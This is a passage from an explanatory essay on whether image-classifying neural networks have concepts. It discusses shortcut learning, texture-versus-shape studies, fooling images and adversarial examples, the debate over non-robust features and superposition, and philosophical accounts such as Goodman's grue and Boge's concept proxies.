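The third premise is that a network that could use either of two cues will not use both equally. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency to settle on a simple rule when a more complex one would also fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues list several sources, including gradient descent, which tends towards simple functions, and cross-entropy, which makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

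The bus example shows how this second effect arises. Take a very small classifier with one weight for yellow, one for outline and a constant. At the start it gives every vehicle a probability of 0.5. Each photograph with a bus outline pushes the outline weight by the difference between the right answer (1 for a school bus, 0 for anything else) and the current probability. The total push is

500 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = 220

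Now suppose the classifier learns colour first. It then gives yellow vehicles a probability of 490/500, or 0.98, and all others 10/500, or 0.02. The 490 yellow school buses now push the outline weight by only 0.02 each, the ten white ones by 0.98 each, and the 60 city buses push it down by 0.02 each:

490 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.98 − 60 × 0.02 = 18.4

The push towards using the outline has shrunk to a twelfth of what it was. It has not disappeared, so with enough training this small classifier would reach the best combination of the two cues. *Navigating Shortcuts* reports, however, that networks with very many weights are especially prone to shortcuts because they can memorise the examples that don't fit. Here those examples include the ten white school buses, which supply 9.8 of the remaining push of 18.4. Once a large network has memorised them, most of that push is gone.

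It is less clear what makes a cue easy to learn. Colour probably is, because it is present in every pixel, whereas a network has to combine many pixels to find an outline. But the star and moon task showed that how easy a cue is also depends on the network. Step size in gradient descent matters too, because large steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

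If "easy" only means "what networks learn first", the third premise is true by definition and explains nothing. It becomes an empirical claim if someone measures ease separately, for example by counting how many photographs a network needs when only one cue is available. Ease is also not the whole explanation. *Navigating Shortcuts* cites work in which networks adopted a spurious cue that was no easier than the relevant one, and other work in which they adopted a spurious cue because the relevant one was noisier. In the bus example, yellow is both easier and more predictive than the outline, so a network's use of yellow would not show whether ease or predictiveness mattered.

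### Texture against shape

The most influential evidence about which cues networks use comes from pictures in which two cues point to different classes. Many researchers used to think that convolutional networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this against the idea that networks rely mainly on texture, the repeating surface pattern of fur, skin or brickwork. They combined photographs of 160 objects and 48 textures into 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. They did this with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another.

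People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The researchers had used only objects and textures that all four networks recognised in the original photographs, so the networks' failures could not be due to an inability to recognise the original cat or elephant skin.

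The usual measure of the result is shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Shape bias is the percentage of decisions that match an image's shape, out of those that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people. Among the networks, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the network's design or its training data caused this. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. A network of this design could therefore learn to use shape, but didn't need to when trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The new network's top five labels included the right one for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs,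 although it had never trained on any. For the ordinary network tested on the repainted photographs, the figure was only 16.4%. This is good evidence for the first two premises, because changing which cues predicted the labels changed which cues the network used.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the test because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network much more texture than shape to go by. The "textures" also contain shapes. The bottle texture, for example, consists of many small bottles. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

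Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. They had 88 people identify the shapes or the textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.29 for the textures, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. They also criticise the formula because it hides how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Low recognition rates also occur in practice. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained networks choose from all 1,000 labels instead of 16, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

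Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is damaged, instead of using images with conflicting cues. They cut photographs into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces with a filter that keeps most edges to reduce texture, and turned the pictures grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

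| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling 36 pieces reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance much more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, such as that of a wheel or an ear, and have no built-in preference for texture. People's performance also fell most when the pieces were small, but by much less. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, came closest to the human results. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so better training alone accounts for the gap between 27.6%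 and 61.8%.

Damage of one kind is hard to compare with damage of another, however. Cutting a bus into 36 pieces and shuffling them may simply destroy more of the picture than smoothing its paintwork does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both on one scale. With fixed, hand-designed measurements of each picture, they compute how far apart the 16 categories lie in relation to the spread within each category. The damage is then

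damage = 1 − (separation after the change) / (separation before it)

For example, if the separation falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The study bent the pictures smoothly instead of cutting them up, used blur to disrupt texture, and compared the effects at equal damage. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from bending, which again suggests that they depend more on texture.

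This reply has a weakness, because blur also softens outlines. Burgert and colleagues compared filters on a measure of preserved shape, where 1 means no loss. Blur at the strength they tested scored 0.66, and the smoothing filter scored 0.80. Some of the apparent dependence on texture in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues could therefore be dependence on fine edges. They acknowledge that their scale may not cleanly separate shape from texture and that their conclusions hold only for the methods and models they tested.

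Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures from 20 categories, rather than mixing the cues, and measured how high each network ranked the right label. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on shape and texture almost equally, with a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But they chose ten categories for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures, so the near-equal result partly reflects that choice and doesn't show what the network relies on in an ordinary photograph.

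These results are largely compatible. A network can follow texture when shape and texture disagree and still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph, just as a classifier might call a yellow taxi a school bus and yet do badly on buses cut into pieces. Good evidence shows that older ImageNet-trained networks followed texture on the conflict pictures while people followed shape, but it is now doubtful that those networks recognised objects mainly by texture. None of the newer work shows that they used the same cues as people, and the basic ResNet-50 was more fragile than people in every column of the table.

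The cues also vary with the subject. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images and found that it depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite images, where fields and housing estates have characteristic patterns. Texture is a reasonable cue for satellite images, and using it to classify the cat with elephant skin is a mistake only because people classify animals by other means.

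### Newer models and other kinds of training

Much of the discussion is still based on networks from the 2010s, but more recent models rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three from DINOv2, a family that learns from pictures without labels. All six relied more on shape in the new test. On the older conflict pictures, two of the three OpenCLIP models did not clearly rely on one cue more than the other, so the result still depends on the test. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), models trained with guidance from language also relied on shape more than standard models did when the two cues conflicted.

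Language brings in a good deal besides a new loss, such as larger and more varied collections of pictures. A cleaner test of the first premise would change only what training rewards. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, do this with models that can learn to classify pictures and also to judge how probable a picture is. An ordinary classifier learns only P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the picture. Their models work with the probability of the picture and label together, which splits into two parts:

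log P(X, Y) = log P(Y | X) + log P(X)

The first part of the training objective rewards correct labels, and the second, generative part rewards giving high probability to pictures like those in the training set. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance, so that α = 0 gives an ordinary classifier and α = 1 a purely generative model. The network's design and size and the photographs stay the same as α changes.

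Shape bias rose with α, and the best mixed models reached almost 0.7, well above ResNet-50. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain this by what each part of the loss requires. Elephant skin is enough to tell an elephant from a cat, so a classifier doesn't have to learn the animal's shape. A model that has to judge whole pictures must also learn that elephant skin normally covers something shaped like an elephant. This fits the argument at the start of the section, because the models relied less on texture once training rewarded more than separating labels.

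A purely generative model's shape bias means little, however, because the model has not learned to assign labels. The models that resembled people most across six tests all had intermediate values of α. The cause may also be simpler. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work by Max Wolff and colleagues, who found that blurring an ordinary classifier's input pictures reproduces part of the advantage that researchers had credited to generative models. Blur removes fine texture, so a classifier can become more human in this respect without learning what whole objects look like.

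### Striped patterns and overturned buses

Shape bias measures whether a network relies more on shape or texture when the two conflict. Two older studies of school buses show how networks respond when most of the usual cues are missing, or when those cues appear without a bus.

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced the black and yellow bars that a network labelled "school bus". They started from random patterns, changed them slightly, kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in some class, and repeated this for thousands of rounds. Communications of the ACM describes the results as regular patterns or television static, which the networks classified as cheetahs, armadillos or motorcycles. With a method that favours regular patterns, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached about 88%.

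Geirhos and colleagues discuss a similar pattern that networks label "guitar". They suggest that the networks learned to detect something like a curved body or strings, which is enough to tell guitars from everything else in the training set. On this reading, the networks generalise to new pictures, but in a way people did not intend.

People can evidently see what the bars have in common with a school bus. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) showed people 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and another taken at random from the rest of the set, and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. About 98% of the participants did better than chance, and the group as a whole did better than chance on 94% of the pictures.

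This narrows the gap between people and networks, but by less than the percentages suggest. To choose "school bus" over, say, "broccoli" for a pattern of black and yellow bars, a person only needs to know the colour of school buses. And people who guess what a machine would answer don't have to believe they are looking at a bus. A network can't indicate uncertainty by refusing to answer, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities doesn't allow it, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in Communications of the ACM. It can still spread its probability over many classes, but this one put almost all of it on "school bus".

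Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) did the reverse, keeping the bus but changing how it looked. They used three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, which they could turn to any angle. A network that recognised the objects in their usual positions gave the wrong label for 97% of all possible poses. It labelled a school bus lying on its side or tilted towards the camera as a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplow, often with high confidence. Nearly all the poses that fooled this network also fooled two others trained on ImageNet, so the cause probably lies more in the training photographs, which rarely show a school bus on its roof, than in one network's design.

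The 97% figure counts every angle equally, including views from directly below that might also puzzle a person, so a direct comparison is more useful. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people and three networks the same photographs, rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and recognised clearly more of them than the networks did.

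Later results are more mixed. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues showed objects in unusual poses to newer networks and to models that handle both pictures and text. Most still did much worse than people, but Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the networks' level. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from taking time to work out what an odd view shows, which a classifier that processes each picture once cannot do. Models have changed a lot since 2024, so poor recognition of unusual poses should not count as a permanent limit of neural networks.

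### People use cues too

An obvious objection to the argument is that people also sort objects by cues. Nobody can see the purpose of a bus, so a driver who recognises one from a distance must rely on its colour, size and lights. If relying on cues shows that a network lacks a concept, it seems to show that people lack concepts too.

Animals and people also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. They also compare networks with students who memorise a chapter and do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. Context influences people too, and they recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings.

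The objection is right that using cues does not by itself prove anything. But people depend much less than networks on any one cue when they recognize objects. They are less affected when the usual background is missing, and in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues they kept at least 96% of their accuracy under every kind of damage except the finest shuffling. The best of the newer models have come close to this, so the difference is one of degree and is shrinking.

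Experience may explain part of this difference too. A child who had seen only yellow school buses might also reject a white one, and people have spent their lives looking at things in rain, in the dark and from odd angles. But Geirhos and colleagues give some reason to doubt that experience explains everything. They trained networks on pictures with a particular kind of visual noise, and the networks beat people on pictures with that noise. However, a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than chance when the noise was an even grain, although the two look much alike to people. The people in these experiments coped with the distortions despite never having practised on most of them. Still, the networks date from 2018 and had seen far fewer kinds of pictures than a person or a current model has.

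A driver also differs from an image classifier in treating yellow as a sign that a vehicle carries schoolchildren, and she knows other signs of the same thing. If she hears that the local school has bought white buses, she will stop relying on the paint, perhaps after a single sentence. An image classifier takes only pixels as input, so the sentence cannot correct it. In the invented example, the network had only colour and outline to use, and its training photographs of non-yellow vehicles with a bus outline showed 60 city buses and 10 school buses. It therefore learned that such vehicles are usually city buses. To reverse that, the engineer would have to find at least 51 more photographs of white school buses, label them and train the network again.

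## Predictive features that people do not use

People can easily understand what is wrong with a rule that relies on yellow paint, because they can see the paint. Networks also use patterns that are much harder to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, had classified correctly, and searched for tiny changes that would make it classify them as ostriches. One photograph showed a school bus, and the altered version looks just like the original to a person. Across 64 pictures, the change averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels a pixel value can take.

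An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it, although people still see the original object. Random changes have a much weaker effect. In tests with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, yet the model still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

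The same altered pictures often fool several networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered test pictures to fool a network trained on the first half, and enlarged the changes somewhat. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these pictures, compared with 2.7% of pictures altered with random noise of the same size. Since the two networks shared no training pictures, the weakness can't come only from accidents of one training set.

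### Early explanations and their problems

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible pictures. Each pocket is so improbable that a test set almost never contains a picture from one, but there is a pocket close to nearly every ordinary picture, much as there is a fraction close to every number. This would explain how a network can do well on tests and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, objected that the pocket hypothesis doesn't explain why different networks misclassify the same pictures, often with the same wrong label. They also found that once a picture had been moved far enough in a direction that fools the network, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of distances, so the regions are broad rather than tiny.

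Their own explanation was that networks are too linear. If *w* stands for a unit's weights, *x* for the picture and η for a small change to it, the unit's weighted sum for the changed picture is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If there are *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and each input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, with an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, that is

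0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 = 10.5

A rise of 10.5 in one class's score multiplies its odds against any other class by more than 36,000. If each input moved up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically change by only about 0.03. This explains why deliberate changes have a much larger effect than noise. It also fits the agreement between networks, since different networks trained on the same task may resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues gave one network's adversarial digits to a simple linear classifier. When both the network and the classifier were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

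Real networks are not as linear as this account requires. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not proved harder to fool. Many small effects can still add up in a network that isn't exactly linear, but this doesn't explain why the weights make the network sensitive to those particular directions.

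Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary between two classes is tilted. Natural photographs occupy something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. A boundary can divide the photographs correctly and still lean so far over that a short step off the sheet crosses it. Tanay and Griffin suspected that this tilt comes from overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set. If so, the changes that make a network label a bus an "ostrich" should contain no information about real ostriches. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction.

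Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of fronts with nothing behind them. Ilyas and colleagues suggest instead that classifiers have learned features that are really in the photographs but that people don't use.

### Useful features and robust features

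Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over pictures and their labels. A feature is *robustly useful* if it still tends to agree with the label after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

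E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

"Inf over δ" means the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful feature is *non-robust* if the average of these lowest values is below zero, which means tiny changes can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose school buses have the label +1 and other vehicles −1. A measure of the bus outline has an average agreement of 0.9 with the label, and tiny changes to the image can lower this by at most 0.1. The measure is robustly useful because at least 0.8 remains. A fine pattern in the pixels has an average agreement of 0.3, but tiny changes can lower this by 0.5, to −0.2, so the pattern is useful but non-robust.

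A classifier that used only this pattern would be right about 62% of the time if the pattern's values followed a bell curve within each class. A network can add up many such patterns, and the sum of 100 that vary independently within each class would give the right label about 99.9% of the time. But if one tiny change shifted all 100 against the label, accuracy would fall to about 2%. Many weak patterns together can therefore make a classifier both accurate and easy to fool.

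Ordinary training rewards the use of such patterns like that of any other cue. Adversarial training changes this by replacing the loss for each picture with the worst loss that a permitted change can cause:

E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

During training, a program keeps altering the pictures to fool the current version of the network, and the network learns to give the original labels anyway. In an early trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, this training reduced a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

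A feature is non-robust only relative to a human standard of similarity, because people decide which changes to a picture are permitted. They choose tiny changes to pixels because these don't alter what they see. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical case in which the data form two bell-shaped clouds. In that case, an ordinary classifier measures distance by how the data vary, and it is vulnerable because that measure differs from the ordinary distance between pictures. Adversarial training produces a mixture of the two measures.

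### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and ships. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but have the label "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

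One version used a random new class for each picture. The other used a fixed scheme, so that all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. Both versions were repeated with nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
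| Altered, with a fixed scheme of new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed scheme is especially surprising because everything a person could see in those pictures was matched with the wrong class. A network that had learned from the visible dogs would have given a new dog the same wrong label. The new network did make this kind of error on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, but it gave the true label for 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information about what real members of each class look like.

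This result is strong evidence that adversarial changes exploit more than accidents of one network or one training set. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on features that people do not use, because the experiment made the visible cues useless or misleading, while a network trained normally can use both.

The second experiment instead removed the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues started with a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph in the network's second-to-last layer. They gave the adjusted picture the photograph's label. The picture should contain the features the robust network used, while anything else in it came from the unrelated picture and did not predict the label. They then trained a new network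 on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

The last two columns of the table give accuracy on CIFAR-10 images after deliberate changes of two sizes. The larger change typically shifts a pixel value by about two brightness levels.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Smaller change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
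| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The design of the network and the use of gradient descent stayed the same, so they can't be the only causes of vulnerability. But the new network was still much easier to fool than the one that supplied the features. The experiment also doesn't identify the removed features. It removed whatever one network did not use after adversarial training, in which people chose which changes to a picture should not affect the network's answer.

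Useful non-robust features could also explain why the same adversarial example fools several networks, because networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-scheme pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### Replies in *Distill*

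The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each replicated the mislabelling experiment, although both had been sceptical.

A change that pushes a dog towards "frog" might make it very slightly greener or rounder, and a network could learn from these faint traces of ordinary, robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-label version, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so such traces explain part of the result for that version. After training on the fixed-scheme version, it classified only 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy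 for that version therefore probably comes mostly from non-robust features.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran constructed changes to images that fooled one network in about 99% of cases but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer in less than 2%. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these changes, the new network got less than 3% of ordinary photographs right and mostly learned the visible objects under their wrong names.

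He also described a task in which each picture is all black or all white, with some noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand even large changes to the pictures. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every test picture by a very small change. Overfitting can therefore make a network vulnerable even when the data have no fragile patterns to learn.

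Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, and that removing bugs from networks will therefore not remove the problem. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this and also support the explanation of why some adversarial examples fool many networks, since his adversarial examples contain no useful features and hardly transfer to other networks.

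Nakkiran's replication, however, weakens a further claim by Engstrom and colleagues, that the network in the fixed-scheme experiment relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel value, rather than the total change, the result reversed. The new network gave the true label for 23.7% of photographs and followed the visible objects for 40.4%. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on how the experimenter makes the changes.

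Eric Wallace questioned how special the original finding is. According to Engstrom and colleagues' summary of his experiments, a network can also learn to classify ordinary photographs when it is trained only on another network's mistakes, without any adversarial changes to the images. For example, a moderately good network might label pictures with green backgrounds "frog", and a second network trained on those labels would learn to associate green with frogs, which is often right. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as another case of learning real features from labels that look wrong. But anyone can see a green background, so a network's success with such labels is not enough to prove that the features are invisible to people.

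The definition is also open to criticism. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural pictures, so every collection of pictures has useful non-robust features by definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, illustrates the problem with what Engstrom and colleagues call "contaminated" features, which are non-robust only because something useless has been mixed into them. If the outline of a bus were mixed with a fragile but meaningless pattern, the mixture could count as useful and non-robust, although only the outline predicts anything. The experimental finding is more secure than the definition. Such mixtures cannot explain the result of the fixed-scheme experiment, because a network that learned them would have attached the visible outline to the wrong label.

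### Later challenges

A pattern that predicts labels may be useful to only one way of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features with models that learn from pictures without labels. Some of these models learn to match two versions of the same picture, some fill in missing parts, and some turn noise into pictures. Non-robust features were of little use to them, whereas robust features and ordinary pictures worked well across all the methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts specific to training with labels.

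The title is a stronger claim than this result supports. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is a real regularity in those photographs, even if some learning methods don't use it. But a property that matters to what a thing is should be useful for more than one task, and the non-robust features do badly on that test. Li and colleagues also found that models trained without labels on robust features were still mostly easy to fool, so removing non-robust features from the data does not always make models hard to fool.

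Another explanation is that the cause lies inside the network. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. Suppose 100 features that have nothing to do with ostriches each overlap with the "ostrich" direction by 0.1. Raising each feature by 0.1, too little to matter for any one of them, moves the network's measure of "ostrich" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that, in small artificial networks, vulnerability to such small changes closely tracked the number of features per dimension, but it left open how much this explains in practice.

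Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. When they changed the amount of superposition in small artificial networks, robustness changed too. Adversarial training also changed the amount of superposition in those networks and in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects attacks to superposition.

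The evidence from ResNet18 shows that adversarial training affects superposition, but this could be a side effect. It does not show that reducing superposition would make such a network harder to fool. The superposition account also has to explain the mislabelling experiment, in which the changes taught a new network to recognise real frogs, even if they merely exploit overlaps in one network. Perhaps networks trained on the same photographs pack their features together in similar ways. The overlapping features might then be ordinary ones, such as feathers or long necks, and the network would differ from people in how it stores them rather than in what it has learned.

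### What people can see in the changes

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but their formal definition requires only that a tiny change can reverse the feature's link to the label. A person might recognise such a pattern if it were easier to see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports evidence that people sometimes can recognise these patterns. The change that fools one network looks like noise, but the noise differs between networks, so averaging the changes from many networks for the same photograph removes much of it. In one case, the average showed frog-like shapes. Other averages mainly covered up features of the original object. The study does not rule out that other factors also fool the networks.

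People may also be slightly susceptible to such changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in a way that could mislead people who had little time to look. For example, people often mistook an altered picture of a cat for a dog. This suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same patterns, although people who can look for longer usually have more information to use. If the altered cat really does look like a dog, a network that calls it a dog has made the same mistake a person might make, so the picture is a poor example of how networks and people differ.

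A study by Zhou and Firestone, in which people guessed which labels networks had given to patterns such as the school bus bars, supports a similar view. In Buckner's account, they suggest that networks model what things look like to people quite well but lack the means to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. This explanation fits the school bus bars better than it fits the altered photograph of a bus, which looks to people only like a bus.

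### Grue emeralds and lens flare

If useful non-robust features are real regularities, a network that uses them might have concepts of a kind that people lack. Buckner approaches this through a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue after *t*, and everybody expects them to be green. Goodman called predicates like "green", which people can extend to new cases, *projectible*. He found no better reason for preferring "green" than that it is entrenched in human practice.

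W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust "green" but does not show that predicates which seem unnatural to them will fail. The features in the mislabelling experiment look unnatural, but they worked on new photographs. Useful non-robust features also differ from "grue" in when they fail. If emeralds stay green, "grue" gives wrong predictions after *t* even if nobody interferes, whereas these features keep working on ordinary photographs and fail when someone alters the pixels.

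Buckner warns against concluding that every feature that predicts well is a real property of the thing pictured. His main example is lens flare, the bright spots and streaks that appear in a photograph when light scatters inside the lens. Flare helps to predict where the sun or a lamp is, so it is not random noise. But its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light, and nobody standing in the scene would see it. Buckner calls such features artefacts. Non-robust features could similarly come partly from how a network processes pictures.

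These features could also be real properties that people can't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. A biologist who ignored those contrasts because she could not see them might fail to explain why the birds choose the mates they do. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on patterns that are just as real and as hard for people to grasp.

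To tell artefacts from real properties, he recommends finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether different methods find the same features, and testing whether intervening on a feature has the expected effects. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to other methods, which, by the second test, is some reason to suspect that these features are artefacts of training with labels. Agreement between two similar classifiers is weaker evidence that a feature is real than it may seem, because both could produce the same artefact.

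Buckner admits that whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want. The director J. J. Abrams, for example, deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flare, so it was part of the intended picture. A fine pixel pattern may be as good as any other cue for sorting photographs from one collection, but it is a poor cue for deciding what a vehicle is, because the pattern in a photograph can be changed without changing the vehicle.

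### Proxies for concepts

In Florian Boge's account of neural networks in science, a network may lack human concepts and still have *functional concept proxies*, his term for parts of a network that occasionally give it abilities like those that concepts give people. A proxy for "school bus" would be a pattern of activations that lets the network treat very different pictures of school buses alike, much as a person with the concept can.

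A network might also develop proxies for properties that no person has a concept of. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him. A network that recognises horses by a photographer's tag is like Clever Hans, whereas an actually smart Hans would succeed by finding something relevant that people do not understand. Scientists could then have a model that makes excellent predictions without learning from it why those predictions are right.

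The account allows for something between a network having the full human concept and merely fitting a curve. However, the word "occasionally" makes it hard to tell proxies from shortcuts. The rule that called every yellow vehicle a school bus correctly labelled 98% of its training photographs, so it could count as a proxy. To exclude it, the account would have to specify which abilities a proxy must provide and how well they must still work when circumstances change.

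Someone who thinks that concepts are abilities might object to the word "proxy". If part of a network did everything that a person's concept does, calling it a proxy would only express a prejudice about what it is made of. The word is more appropriate when the part has some of those abilities but lacks others.

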